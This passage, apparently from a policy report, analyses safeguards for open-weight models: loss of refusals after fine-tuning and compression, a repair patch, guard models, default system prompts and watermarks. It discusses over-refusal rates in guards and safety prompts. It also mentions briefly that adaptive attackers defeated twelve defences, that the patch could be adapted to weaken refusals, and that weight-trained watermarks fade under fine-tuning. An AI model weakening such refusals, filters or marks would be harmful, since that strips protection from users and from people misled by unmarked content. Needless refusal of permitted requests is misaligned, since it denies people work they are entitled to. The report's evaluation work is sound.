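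An average across models can hide large changes in individual models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a group of small models refused, on average, 18.6% of harmless requests before compression and 19.1% at 4 bits. But refusals rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Neither this study nor Kaya's found a significant change at 8 bits after correcting for the number of comparisons, so Kaya recommends 8-bit copies to anyone with enough memory.

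Compression probably matters less than fine-tuning in estimating what a tuned checkpoint is worth, at least in common 4-bit formats. It could still matter a lot for one popular model, because a few repackagers supply many of the copies people download. Those repackagers may miss a problem if they check only text quality. Kaya made a version of Llama-3.2-3B with half the usual rounding error that predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original, but its compliance rate on the jailbreak prompts was 5.8 points lower.

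### A repair patch and the people who might use it

Han and Takahashi also built a patch, the Safety Direction Adapter, for derivatives that have lost some of their refusals. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the family's tuned checkpoint and record its activations. In each layer, the difference between the two averages gives a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The patch adjusts the derivative's weights to strengthen each layer's output along that direction, by 20% in the small models. It needs no further training, and a deployer can load it like any other adapter and remove it later. Finding the directions for a small model takes a minute or two on a single graphics processor, and the same patch fits the whole family.

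The table gives the average scores for the eight Llama models before and after the patch.

| Score | Instruct | Eight models, unpatched | Eight models, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 |
| Cyber misuse | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| General ability | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

The patched models scored higher than Instruct for safety and recovered about 60% of the loss for cyber misuse, but they refused harmless requests slightly more often. In the Qwen family, the patch raised scores by 3.5 points for safety and 9.0 for cyber misuse, and lowered the score for answering harmless requests by 1.9.

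These gains may be overstated. Han and Takahashi made the patch from one part of each benchmark and tested it on the rest, so the test prompts closely resembled the ones used to make it. The choice of judge matters even more. The Llama models' safety gain was 8.5 points by majority vote of three judges, but using either of two of those judges alone would have shown no gain.

The patch also lowered the average of all four scores for three of the eight Llama models, including the programming model. For four derivatives of the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, it raised the safety score by 5.6 points but lowered the score for answering harmless requests by 7.6 points. An older method called RESTA improved the eight Llama models as much overall as the patch did, with a smaller gain in safety and slightly fewer refusals of harmless requests.

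To use the patch, a deployer has to suspect that the model's refusals are damaged, know that a patch exists and find the right one for the model's family. The bank might do all this, but the hobbyist wouldn't, because his companion app seems to work. He would have the patch only if the person who published the derivative or the company hosting it had already attached the patch.

In the invented example, careless deployers would cause 180 units of harm without safety tuning. The tuned checkpoint is working where 85% of that harm would arise, and it prevents 70% of the harm there. If fine-tuning cuts that effect to 40% for half of these deployers, the group causes about 23 more units of harm. A patch that restored half of the lost protection would prevent about 11 units if every affected deployer had it, but only about one unit if one in ten did.

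Han and Takahashi plan to review the patches for misuse risks before releasing them, because someone could adapt them to weaken refusals. That is a reasonable precaution, but any restriction on access would also make the patches harder for careless deployers to get.

### A before-and-after test

To find out whether a model has lost its refusals, a deployer has to test it directly, which doesn't require the patch. Reading the model card isn't enough, because Han and Takahashi found that the safety notes on model cards were a poor guide to how models scored.

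1. Score the parent. Check which checkpoint the derivative really came from, since a name or a safety label can mislead. Test that checkpoint on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound risky, using the same system prompt and settings as the finished product. If the parent is a base checkpoint, score its tuned counterpart too, because the deployer could have used that instead.

2. Score the derivative on the same prompts. Use the exact file that will run in the product, after any fine-tuning and compression. If customers can change the system prompt, test without it as well. A few dozen prompts aren't enough. Even with 400, Kaya's estimate of a 10-point change had a margin of about 4 points either way. Someone should also read a sample of the replies, because in one of Kaya's tests the AI judge found harm in 21% of them and the human reader in 38%.

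3. Compare the overall rates, not individual answers. Kaya's 8-bit copies got a different label from the original on 3% to 10% of prompts, although their overall rates hardly changed. The derivative should also meet a fixed limit on harmful compliance, because the parent may be poor. One of the models that Cao and colleagues used complied with 24.3% of harmful requests before they fine-tuned it.

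4. Ship, patch or withhold. Ship the model if both its loss and its overall rate are within limits set before the test. If they aren't, apply a patch or retrain on different data, then run the whole test again, including the harmless requests. Withhold the model if it still fails. The limits should be stricter for anyone who plans to publish the weights, because, as Casper and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably recall copies that other people have downloaded.

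## Finding out who runs guard models and default system prompts

A deployer whose model has lost some of its refusals can add a guard model instead of repairing the model itself. The model may also be following a default system prompt that the deployer has never seen. Neither safeguard is in the weights, so testing the weights doesn't show which deployers use them.

### One message through a guard model

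Suppose the bank runs Llama Guard 4, and a customer asks its assistant how to move money out of his mother's account without her noticing. The bank's program sends the question to the guard before the chat model receives it. The guard's template adds Meta's instructions and a list of 14 hazard categories. The guard then generates either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a category code. Nvidia's model catalogue lists fraud under non-violent crimes, so the right answer is probably "unsafe" and "S2".

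The bank's program controls what happens to the labeled request, which it might refuse, pass to an employee or only record. If the question goes through, the chat model writes a reply, and the program sends the guard the question and the reply together. According to *Llama Guard*, a guide from the software company Mozilla.ai, the guard classifies the reply in the context of the question. If the label is "unsafe", the program can show the customer a stock message instead of the reply.

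A deployer can also run just one of the two checks. Checking the question can catch a problem before the chat model starts to reply. Checking only the reply gives the chat model a chance to handle the question well, perhaps by explaining how to get legal authority over a parent's account. In Meta's internal tests, checking questions reduced violations more than checking replies did, but it also led to more refusals.

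Replies are harder to check when the product shows them as the model writes them. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for connecting guards to chat models, checks 200 tokens (word fragments) at a time by default. Larger pieces mean fewer checks but a longer wait for the first words (*Exstill*, 2026).

Llama Guard 4's categories include hate, self-harm, sexual content, elections and weapons of mass destruction. None clearly covers telling a small child where to find matches, as the teddy bear Kumma did. Meta recommends that deployers filter content according to their own guidelines and audience, but a fixed list of categories can only partly meet those needs.

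Deployers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard write their own policy in ordinary language instead of using a fixed list of risks. The guard reasons about each message under that policy before giving a verdict. *FinVault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that handle money, used a policy covering six risks, including fraud, social engineering and exposure of sensitive data. The guard returned its reasoning, a verdict and the rules that the message broke. A toymaker could add a rule about matches in one sentence, but a company that didn't think to test its toy in a long conversation may not think to add that rule either.

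The download page offers such a company little help. The sample code on OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page sends the model two questions, "Who are you?" and "What is the capital of France?" Neither example includes a policy, so anyone who copies the code gets a model that answers questions but doesn't filter anything. OpenAI does link to a guide on writing policies, and it warns that the model works correctly only with its own conversation format.

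### What a guard costs

Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, which need about 24 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes each. An 8-billion-parameter chat model needs about 16 gigabytes at the same precision, or about 4 if a hobbyist uses a 4-bit copy. The guard could therefore need more memory than the model it protects. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard needs at least 12 gigabytes, according to LM Studio's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page, and the larger one needs an H100, an expensive data-centre processor. But the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has only 0.6 billion parameters and would fit on most laptops.

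The delay from a guard model is usually short. *RealGuard* (2026) lists about 62 milliseconds per check for Llama Guard 4, so checking both the question and the reply would add roughly an eighth of a second. gpt-oss-safeguard takes longer because it writes out its reasoning first. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which messages its internal version of the model should check, and that it sometimes runs this check in the background, so the user may have read the reply before it finishes.

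Deployers without the hardware to run a guard model can rent one. DeepInfra's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page lists it at $0.18 per million tokens. In the *FinVault* tests, Llama Guard 4 used about 748 tokens per case. At that usage and price, checking each of 10,000 exchanges twice would cost about $2.70. The older Llama Guard 3 used about 877 tokens per case, and Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* page lists it at $0.484 per million input tokens. The same checks would cost about $8.50 with that model.

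Even a hobbyist could afford that, but he may not have the time or interest to find a guard model, accept Meta's licence, write the code that calls it and decide what his app should do when it flags a user's message about self-harm. This work takes about as long for an app with ten users as for one with a million, so it is the greatest burden for small deployers.

### How accurate guards are

Researchers usually score guards with a measure called F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged items that are really harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that the guard flags:

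$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A guard scores 100 only if it flags every harmful item and nothing else. *Exstill* compared several guards on the same 72,229 items in six languages. The last two rows of the table show how often each guard flagged harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Qwen3Guard-4B |
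|---|---|---|---|
| F1, English prompts | 75.8 | 86.3 | 89.9 |
| F1, English replies | 68.1 | 80.8 | 83.7 |
| F1, prompts in five other languages | 56.3 | 83.4 | 88.3 |
| F1, replies in five other languages | 60.1 | 79.0 | 82.5 |
| Harmless prompts flagged, PHTest | 6.8% | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| Harmless prompts flagged, OR-Bench hard set | 10.6% | 90.5% | 82.2% |

Exstill, a chip company, has trained two guards of its own, so it has an interest in finding fault with existing ones. But other tests give similar results. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) found an average F1 of 69.1 for Llama Guard 4 and 80.7 for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard on five sets of prompts. *RealGuard* reports scores for Llama Guard 4 of about 65 on requests and 64 on replies. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports 80.9 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard on replies, almost exactly Exstill's figure.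 All these teams were also promoting their own guards, but their results agree fairly well even though they used different test items.

Meta objects to such comparisons because each guard was trained on a different policy. A benchmark may count something as harmful that Llama Guard's categories don't cover, so the guard loses points for following Meta's rules. That probably explains some of the gap, but Llama Guard did not do much better in Meta's own tests. Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe English replies and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. In seven other languages, it caught only 43% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 3% of safe ones.

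Small differences in F1 mean little, because people often disagree about what is harmful. Ferrao and colleagues asked annotators to label 1,275 difficult prompts from a widely used dataset. The annotators' labels matched the dataset's for only 72% of the prompts.

The same study found that a deployer may not need a separate guard. With suitable instructions, the ordinary chat model Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.9 as a classifier, higher than Llama Guard 4. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b scored 80.3, against 80.7 for the guard that OpenAI built from it. The ordinary models' scores are probably slightly too high, because each is the best result from several prompts. The hobbyist could still run a second check with the model he already has and avoid the extra memory, but the model would probably miss many of the same requests both times.

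False alarms matter more in a real product than F1 suggests, because almost all real messages are harmless. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that a version of Llama Guard rejected 11 of 805 ordinary instructions, or 1.4%. If the bank's customers send 100,000 messages a day and 100 are harmful, a guard that catches 70% of the harmful ones and flags 1.4% of the rest will stop 70 harmful messages and about 1,400 harmless ones. Roughly 95% of its alarms would be false. A manager who sees customers complain may well ask the engineer to turn the guard off. The bank could instead send flagged messages to a second, more careful check, but that takes more engineering.

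Benchmarks also count a catch even when the chat model would have refused the request anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that four guards were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request that a safety-tuned model refused as one it answered. A guard with a recall of 70% may therefore prevent much less than 70% of the harm that gets past a good safety-tuned model. It should do better beside a base model, or a derivative that no longer refuses, because those models would have answered the obvious requests it catches.

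Real conversations can also be harder to moderate than benchmarks. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which moderation systems built on language models caught as few as 43.1% of complex violations in real-world data. They also note that some guards read only about 4,096 tokens at a time. A deployer using one of these guards would have to choose which part of an hour-long conversation with a toy to check.

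### Downloads of guards and chat models

The obvious way to estimate how many deployers install a guard is to compare its downloads with those of the chat model it accompanies. Hugging Face shows each model's downloads over the past month, and some hosting companies appear to copy these figures into their own catalogues.

| Date | Chat model | Downloads | Guard | Downloads | Guards per 100 chat models |
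|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.17 million | Llama-Guard-3-8B | 365,000 | 16.8 |
| January 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.85 million | Llama-Guard-3-8B | 393,000 | 6.7 |
| March 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2 million | Llama-Guard-3-8B | 45,000 | 0.7 |
| April 2026 | gpt-oss-20b | 7.35 million | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 42,900 | 0.6 |
| April 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | 4.34 million | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 50,400 | 1.2 |

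The first row comes from Hugging Face's *Meta Llama models* and pairs the guard with a slightly older chat model. The next two come from the catalogue of the hosting company Featherless AI and, for March, from its *Llama 3.1 Models*. The last two come from OpenAI's Hugging Face profile.

In every row, people downloaded the guard far less often than the chat model, but the ratio varies too much to serve as an estimate of uptake. Downloads of Llama Guard 3 fell by 89% between January and March 2026, while downloads of the chat model rose. The more likely explanation is that a few automated systems that had been fetching the guard repeatedly stopped, since nine in ten of its users are very unlikely to have given it up in two months. Downloads of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b fell similarly, from 50,400 in April to 5,595 in August.

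Even steady download counts could make uptake look too low or too high. As with chat models, one download can serve thousands of customers, and a deployer who rents a guard from DeepInfra doesn't download anything. The counts also miss deployers who use a guard from a different developer or, as Ferrao and colleagues' results suggest they could, an ordinary chat model. On the other hand, the counts include researchers who download guards to test them or to label data, not to protect anyone.

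Many people who download a chat model don't need a guard. A student who runs a model on her own laptop to summarise lecture notes would gain almost nothing from one. It would be more useful to compare guard downloads with the number of products that other people use, but download counts don't separate those products from private experiments.

The download figures from LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, are small but steadier. Its page for *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, the smaller version of the model, showed about 5,000 downloads in April 2026 and 8,200 in August. That suggests some real interest among people who run models at home, though they may only have been trying it out.

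### What would measure uptake

Surveys of companies don't establish who runs guard models either. Netskope (2026) reports that 73% of the organisations it surveyed had deployed AI tools, but only 7% had governance that enforced security and policy in real time. Pynt's *GenAI Application Security Report Overview* covers 250 responses and reports that 54% had fully deployed security for language models. Both companies sell security products. More importantly, neither figure measures the use of guard models. "Security" could mean protecting passwords or restricting what employees paste into a chatbot, and a company could do both without filtering the chatbot's replies.

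No one appears to have published the share of deployers who run a guard model, either overall or separately for careful and careless ones. The 60% and 10% in the invented example therefore remain assumptions. Four kinds of data could replace them.

Application code is the easiest source to study. 10a Labs searched GitHub for projects built on uncensored models. Researchers could do the same for projects that load an ordinary open-weight chat model, then check how many also call a guard model. They would need to read a sample by hand, since a project can include a guard in its code without switching it on. They would also miss private code, which probably includes the code of most banks and toymakers.

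Hosting companies have better data. Cloudflare could count how many of its chat model customers also send their messages to Llama Guard. Microsoft could report how many customers leave its default filter on and how much of their traffic it covers. The share of traffic matters more than the share of customers, because the inheritance rate in the worth formula is a share of use.

Testers could also examine finished products from outside, as PIRG did with toys. Each guard wrongly flags certain harmless prompts that most chat models would answer, so a product that blocks many of those prompts probably runs that guard. This test would serve the same purpose as the blood tests in the HIV trial. A product's refusals of harmful prompts don't show whether it has a guard, because the chat model may be refusing by itself.

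The last source is a survey. Companies could be asked which program checks the model's replies, what happens when that program flags one, and when it last did, rather than just whether they have security. A company that doesn't run a guard would find the last two questions hard to answer, so the answers would show which companies claim to have a guard but don't use it.

### How a default system prompt reaches the model

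A default system prompt doesn't require any of this work from the deployer. A chat model receives a conversation as one string of text. A small file called the chat template builds that string from the separate messages, marking where each one begins and who sent it. If the deployer hasn't written a system prompt, the template can insert one. A hobbyist who starts a model with three lines of sample code may be using instructions he has never read.

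He can lose them just as easily. In many templates the default is only a fallback, so any system prompt he writes, even two sentences about a cheerful companion, replaces all of it, including any safety instructions. Some programs also have a separate interface that lets him send text to the model without the template. If he downloads a repackaged copy, the repackager may have rewritten the template to suit another program, or a fine-tuning tool may have saved its own version. The model still replies in each case, so he has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

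Meta once used a default prompt as a safeguard. When it released Llama 2 in July 2023, its sample code put a long prompt before each conversation, telling the model to be "helpful, respectful and honest" and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Users complained that the model refused harmless requests. In August, Meta recommended removing the prompt as the default and kept it only as an example. People who downloaded the sample code after that got the same model without the safety prompt.

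The French company Mistral made its safety prompt optional from the start, and its hosted service left the prompt off unless the customer turned it on. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2023) recommended a prompt, shorter than Llama 2's, about care, respect and avoiding harmful content. With this prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in a test, but the paper doesn't report how many it declined without it. The prompt lowered the model's score on a test of conversation quality from 6.84 out of 10 to 6.58, while Llama 2's prompt lowered it to 6.38.

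Röttger, Kirk and colleagues tested models with and without these prompts in *XSTest* (2024), using 250 safe requests that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe requests with Meta's prompt and 14% without it. It refused the great majority of the unsafe requests either way, so the prompt's main effect was to block harmless ones. The safety prompt did more good with Mistral's model, which had much less safety training. It led that model to refuse more of the unsafe requests, but also some more of the safe ones.

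These models are old, and newer ones may respond to such prompts differently. Still, a safety prompt seems to help most when the model's own refusals are weak. This fits Han and Takahashi's audit, where the shared safety prompt may have made up for the refusals that one model had lost.

Several widely used models no longer have a default prompt that could help in this way. Llama 3.1's template adds little more than dates. Qwen2.5's identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant from Alibaba Cloud. The template for gpt-oss gives the model's identity, some dates and the reasoning effort. It also puts the deployer's instructions in a separate message, so they don't replace the default. This would help preserve safety instructions if the default contained any. Meta's suggested prompt for Llama 4, described earlier, is partly meant to reduce refusals. A deployer who replaces any of these prompts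 gives up very little protection.

### Which one careless deployers lack more often

Careless deployers are almost certainly more likely to lack a guard model than the default system prompt, because they have to install the guard themselves, while the default prompt stays in place unless they replace it. Nobody has measured how often they replace it, but those who build products have a strong reason to, since a system prompt is the easiest way to give an app its character. Careless deployers who keep the default are probably only trying out a model.

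That makes a default prompt worth less than its inheritance rate suggests. Suppose that 60 of the 90 careless deployers in the invented example write their own system prompt and 30 keep the default. The default prompt then runs for 33% of them, compared with 10% for the filter. Suppose also that it is a real safety prompt that prevents 20% of the harm where it runs. If every careless deployer causes 2 units of harm, the prompt prevents 12 units, nearly as much as the filter's 14.4.

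But the 60 who write their own prompts probably have more users and cause more harm. If they cause 2.7 units of harm each and the other 30 cause 0.6 each, the group's total is still 180 units, but the default prompt prevents only 3.6 because most of the harm comes from deployers who don't use it.

Deployers also lose the two safeguards for different reasons. A toymaker without a guard may never have heard of guards, and a free one that was already running would solve the problem. A toymaker who replaces a default prompt is doing what the developer invited him to do, and he would do it again. A safety prompt would survive only if the template added his instructions to the default instead of replacing it. A few people, like the owners of the exposed machines described earlier, replace the prompt in order to weaken the model's refusals, and neither change would stop them.

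### Whether guards help only the careful

Critics of guard models can argue that only deployers who were already careful install them. This is probably close to true for guards that deployers have to download separately, because installing one takes knowledge and effort, and a careless deployer by definition lacks at least one of these. Karne's results strengthen the criticism. A careful deployer who keeps a well-trained tuned checkpoint already has refusals that cover many of the requests a guard would catch. A careless deployer who has damaged those refusals would gain more from a guard but is less likely to have one.

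A guard run by a careful deployer, such as a bank, also restrains people who mean harm, because it checks fraudsters' requests too. The value of this depends on how much harm they would do through careful deployers' products without the guard, and on whether they would switch to another model after the bank's assistant refused their requests.

The person who installs a guard need not be the deployer. Microsoft's default filter reaches customers who have never thought about filtering, and François and colleagues note that some companies also rewrite risky prompts before their hosted models receive them. Suppose that 30% of the careless deployers in the invented example rent their model from one host, and that the host turns on a filter which 90% of them keep. The rest install filters at the old rate of 10%. Now 34% of careless deployers have the filter, and it prevents about 49 units of harm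 in that group instead of 14.4. The host's decision raises the filter's total value by 60%, from 57.6 units to about 92, without making any deployer more careful.

A host can also run a better filter than any of its customers could build. *Exstill* summarises Anthropic's published figures for its Claude models. In Anthropic's tests, its first set of classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing use by 23.7% and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A later version increased computing use by only about 1% and refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month. At the bank's 100,000 messages a day, that rate would produce about 50 false alarms instead of 1,400.

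Anthropic screens messages partly by reading the chat model's internal activations, and sends only questionable ones to a second check that uses more compute. Google does something similar with Gemini, where the first check sends about 8% of traffic to the second. Anyone who has a model's weights could in principle do the same, but they would have to train the first check separately for each model. A host can spread the cost of that training over millions of users, which a hobbyist can't do.

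A shared filter applies the same categories to a bank, a hospital and a toymaker, and its mistakes affect all of them. If it blocks too many of the hospital's legitimate questions, the hospital will switch it off or move to another host. It also won't stop a determined attacker. *Exstill* cites a study in which attackers who adapted to each defence got past all twelve they tried, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The estimate of 92 units therefore assumes that the filter prevents no deliberate misuse. Deliberate misusers would avoid a host that filters anyway.

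Not every host installs a filter for its customers. Cloudflare and DeepInfra list Llama Guard as a separate model with its own price, so a customer has to know about it and write the code that calls it. Kumma ran on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could have checked every reply before a child heard it. OpenAI offered FoloToy tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG couldn't establish whether FoloToy had to use them.

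## Finding out who keeps a watermark

A bank that runs a guard model protects its own customers and reputation, but a watermark mostly helps people who had no part in making the image. Suppose a charity uses an image generator to make an image of the river Maas flooding Maastricht for an emergency drill. The company that runs the generator decides whether to mark the image. The charity gains almost nothing from the mark, because it already knows where the image came from. If someone later reposts the image as news, the mark could help a family in Maastricht learn that it was generated before they decide whether to leave home.

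A watermark's drawbacks fall on the company and its users. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would mark their text. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026) that within days, dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions. One worried that Claude would mark his own words even when it had only translated or spell-checked them. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the same problem for press officers who write their own releases and use Claude to tidy them.

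The backlash seems to have been small. Anthropic reported no rise in cancellations, and Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* found no evidence of a serious loss of customers. But the fear of losing customers can stop a company from adding a watermark. In 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* described a text watermark that OpenAI had had ready for about a year but had not released. Some ChatGPT users had said they would use the product less if it watermarked their text.

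### A mark in the choice of words

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a separate step in the program picks one. A watermark can be added at that step. In one common design, the program uses a secret key and the previous word to choose a quarter of the vocabulary as "favoured", then makes those words somewhat more likely. The favoured quarter changes with each word, so the same words don't turn up too often. Someone with the key can work out which words the program favoured at each point and count how often the text uses them.

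Suppose a passage has 200 words. In unmarked text, about 50 of them would be favoured by chance. If the detector finds 80, it calculates a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance:

$$z = \frac{80 - 50}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}} \approx 4.9$$

Only about two unmarked passages in a million would score that high. A 20-word passage with the same proportion of favoured words would have 8 instead of the expected 5, giving a z-score of about 1.5. Roughly one in ten unmarked passages of that length would score at least as high. A watermark can therefore identify an essay much more reliably than a short post.

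Claude's watermark is a version of Google's SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that several words often fit a sentence equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", and that a random number normally decides between them. The watermark instead gets that number from a key and the previous few words, which doesn't make any word more likely overall. Someone with the key can then check whether the text matches the choices the key would have produced.

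A watermark leaves little to detect where there is only one right word, as in factual statements and much computer code. Proofreading also leaves few traces, because nearly all the words are still the writer's. A translation carries the full mark, because Claude chooses every word. The man who cancelled was therefore right about translations, but he probably had less reason to worry about spell-checking.

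### A mark in the weights

A watermark added during generation depends on the program that runs the model. When the developer runs that program, deployers get the watermark whether they want it or not. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes, for example, that there is no way to turn Claude's off. But a hobbyist who builds an app on a downloaded model chooses the program himself. Unless that program includes the watermark, his app's text has none, even though he never removed anything.

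Developers can instead train the model's weights to produce the pattern, so that it appears whatever program runs the model. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested whether such marks survive the changes people ordinarily make to a model. They marked Llama-2-7B, altered it, and generated 100 passages of 200 tokens from each version. They set the detector to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked text, so a detection rate near 5% means the mark is effectively gone. The table gives results for weights trained to imitate the favoured-word design, with fine-tuning lasting 2,500 steps.

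| Change to the model | Passages detected |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits | 98–99% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% |
| Adapter trained on maths problems | 99% |
| Full fine-tuning on maths problems | 55% |
| Adapter trained on general web text | 52% |
| Full fine-tuning on general web text | 22% |

The compression result is encouraging because many people run 4-bit copies. The merging test was harsher than most real merges, which usually combine models that all descend from the marked one. Fine-tuning is the bigger problem for careless deployers. The mark faded faster in text about the fine-tuning subject than in other text. If the bank fine-tunes a marked model on support tickets, the mark will probably weaken most in replies to customers, the text that leaves the bank.

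Later results are mixed. *MarkTune* (2025) describes another mark trained into the weights, tested at a stricter limit of 1% false alarms. Detection fell from 96.4% to 75.4% after 8-bit compression and to 58.4% after merging, so compression does weaken some marks. The stricter limit probably explains part of the difference from the earlier test. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports a method that survives merging better than the favoured-word mark in the table, with no loss of performance before the merge.

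More training on marked text also helps a watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on about 9 billion tokens of marked text instead of 40 million. After the model was fine-tuned at length on web text, the detector caught 63% of passages instead of 47%, again with 1% false alarms. They warn that this would be expensive for a large model. The extra training would not stop a deliberate misuser either. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, concludes that no watermark is secure against a dedicated attacker who has the weights.

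### Which image generators mark their output

Companies mark images mainly with watermarks, which change the pixels slightly, and metadata, which is a note stored in the image file. The industry standard C2PA adds a cryptographic signature to the metadata so that others can check who wrote it. Metadata is easy to lose by accident. OpenAI says that uploading an image, resizing it, changing its file format or taking a screenshot can strip or break the metadata. Watermarks generally hold up better, and the survey of threats reports that Google's is over 99% robust to common edits.

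The best evidence on who uses either kind comes from Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They chose 50 widely used image generators from Google results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face. They made at least two images with each generator at its standard settings, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a request for an obvious deepfake. They counted a system as marking its output if their tools found a machine-readable mark or its documentation described one.

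| Type of system | Systems | Mark at least some images |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own product | 10 | 8 |
| Product that reaches another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Product that uses another company's model under its own brand | 15 | 3 |
| **All** | **50** | **19 (38%)** |

The 38% (19 of 50 systems) is a generous figure. Five of the 19 marked only some of their images, and only 8 had a watermark in the pixels. The other 11 relied on metadata, in some cases backed by a fingerprint of the image. But Rijsbosch and colleagues may have missed marks that no public tool can detect, and saving images without a download button may have lost some metadata.

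However, the 38% is a share of systems. The share of images with a mark was probably higher, because ChatGPT and Gemini both marked their output and surely produce far more pictures than most of the small apps in the sample.

The developers' own products marked images most often, probably because those companies benefit from it. Several also run a social network or search engine that unlabelled AI images could clutter, and they want to keep such images out of their training data. Smaller companies have less to gain, and some sell subscriptions that let users remove the mark. Of the nine systems that put a visible label on their images, five let users remove it.

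A developer's own marking often doesn't reach the companies that build on its model. According to an archived news report in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI offered software developers a version of its video generator, Sora, that added neither the visible watermark nor the metadata that ordinary users got.

### The mark that Stable Diffusion's interfaces dropped

Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, shows how easily such a default can disappear. The sample program its developers released with it in August 2022 added an invisible watermark and ran a safety checker that screened pictures for explicit content. Both were in the program and not in the weights, so anyone who built a new interface had to add them again to keep them.

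Many systems evidently didn't keep the watermark. Stability AI, the company behind later versions of Stable Diffusion, and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux models, publish the code for an invisible watermark with some of their models. Excluding Stability AI's own site, 18 systems in the 2025 sample were described as using a model from one of these companies or a model based on one. Only three added the invisible watermark, and each did so in only some of its images. Two others attached metadata, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found no mark in images from the remaining 13. These included the Hugging Face interfaces for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and XL, where a visitor could type a prompt and get an unmarked picture without installing anything.

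Some of the 13 may have had no mark to drop, because the two companies don't mark all their models. The study tested only for marks, so it doesn't show how often the safety checker was left out. But it is unlikely that so many interface makers meant to help people deceive others. For most of them, adding a watermark was probably extra work that no customer had asked for. They are careless deployers by the earlier test, since keeping an invisible mark that came already working would have taken them almost no effort.

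### Whether anyone looks for the mark

Large companies have marked more of their output since that study. *SynthID-Image* (2025) reports that Google watermarks all its AI-generated images. Anthropic says about 190 organisations have signed the EU's code on marking AI content. Bonk (2026) reports in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* that OpenAI planned to mark text and code generated in the EU. No one appears to have repeated the study of 50 generators under the new rules, so the current share is unknown.

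Newer audits test whether platforms label AI-generated content, since a mark does nothing until someone checks for it. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, the five platforms together labelled 169 of 516 posts.

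Some of the failures began with the generator. Meta's tool didn't seem to attach C2PA metadata, although Meta helps to run the group behind the standard. Labelling could work well when the generator marked its output. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every OpenAI image and video in the March audit, according to the news-industry standards body IPTC.

Readers who want to check for a watermark themselves have few tools. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 large providers of image, video and audio generators. Seven had no public detector, and only one of the others' detectors recognised every test image from its own company's generator. Text is no easier to check. Scott Aaronson, who proposed the family of methods behind Claude's watermark while he worked at OpenAI, was "disappointed" that the public still lacked effective tools, according to Byrne's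 *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (2026).

### What a mark shows, and what its absence shows

Even with perfect detectors, the value of a mark depends on who keeps it. Suppose a reader scrolls past 1,000 realistic images, of which 600 are photographs, 360 are AI images that people made honestly and 40 are AI images that people made to deceive. If 90% of the honest makers and 5% of the deceivers keep the mark, and the detector makes no mistakes, the numbers are:

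| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Honest AI images | 324 | 36 | 360 |
| Deceptive AI images | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| **All** | **326** | **674** | **1,000** |

A marked image is certainly AI-made, but there is only a 0.6% chance that its maker meant to deceive anyone, so the mark is a poor reason to suspect them.

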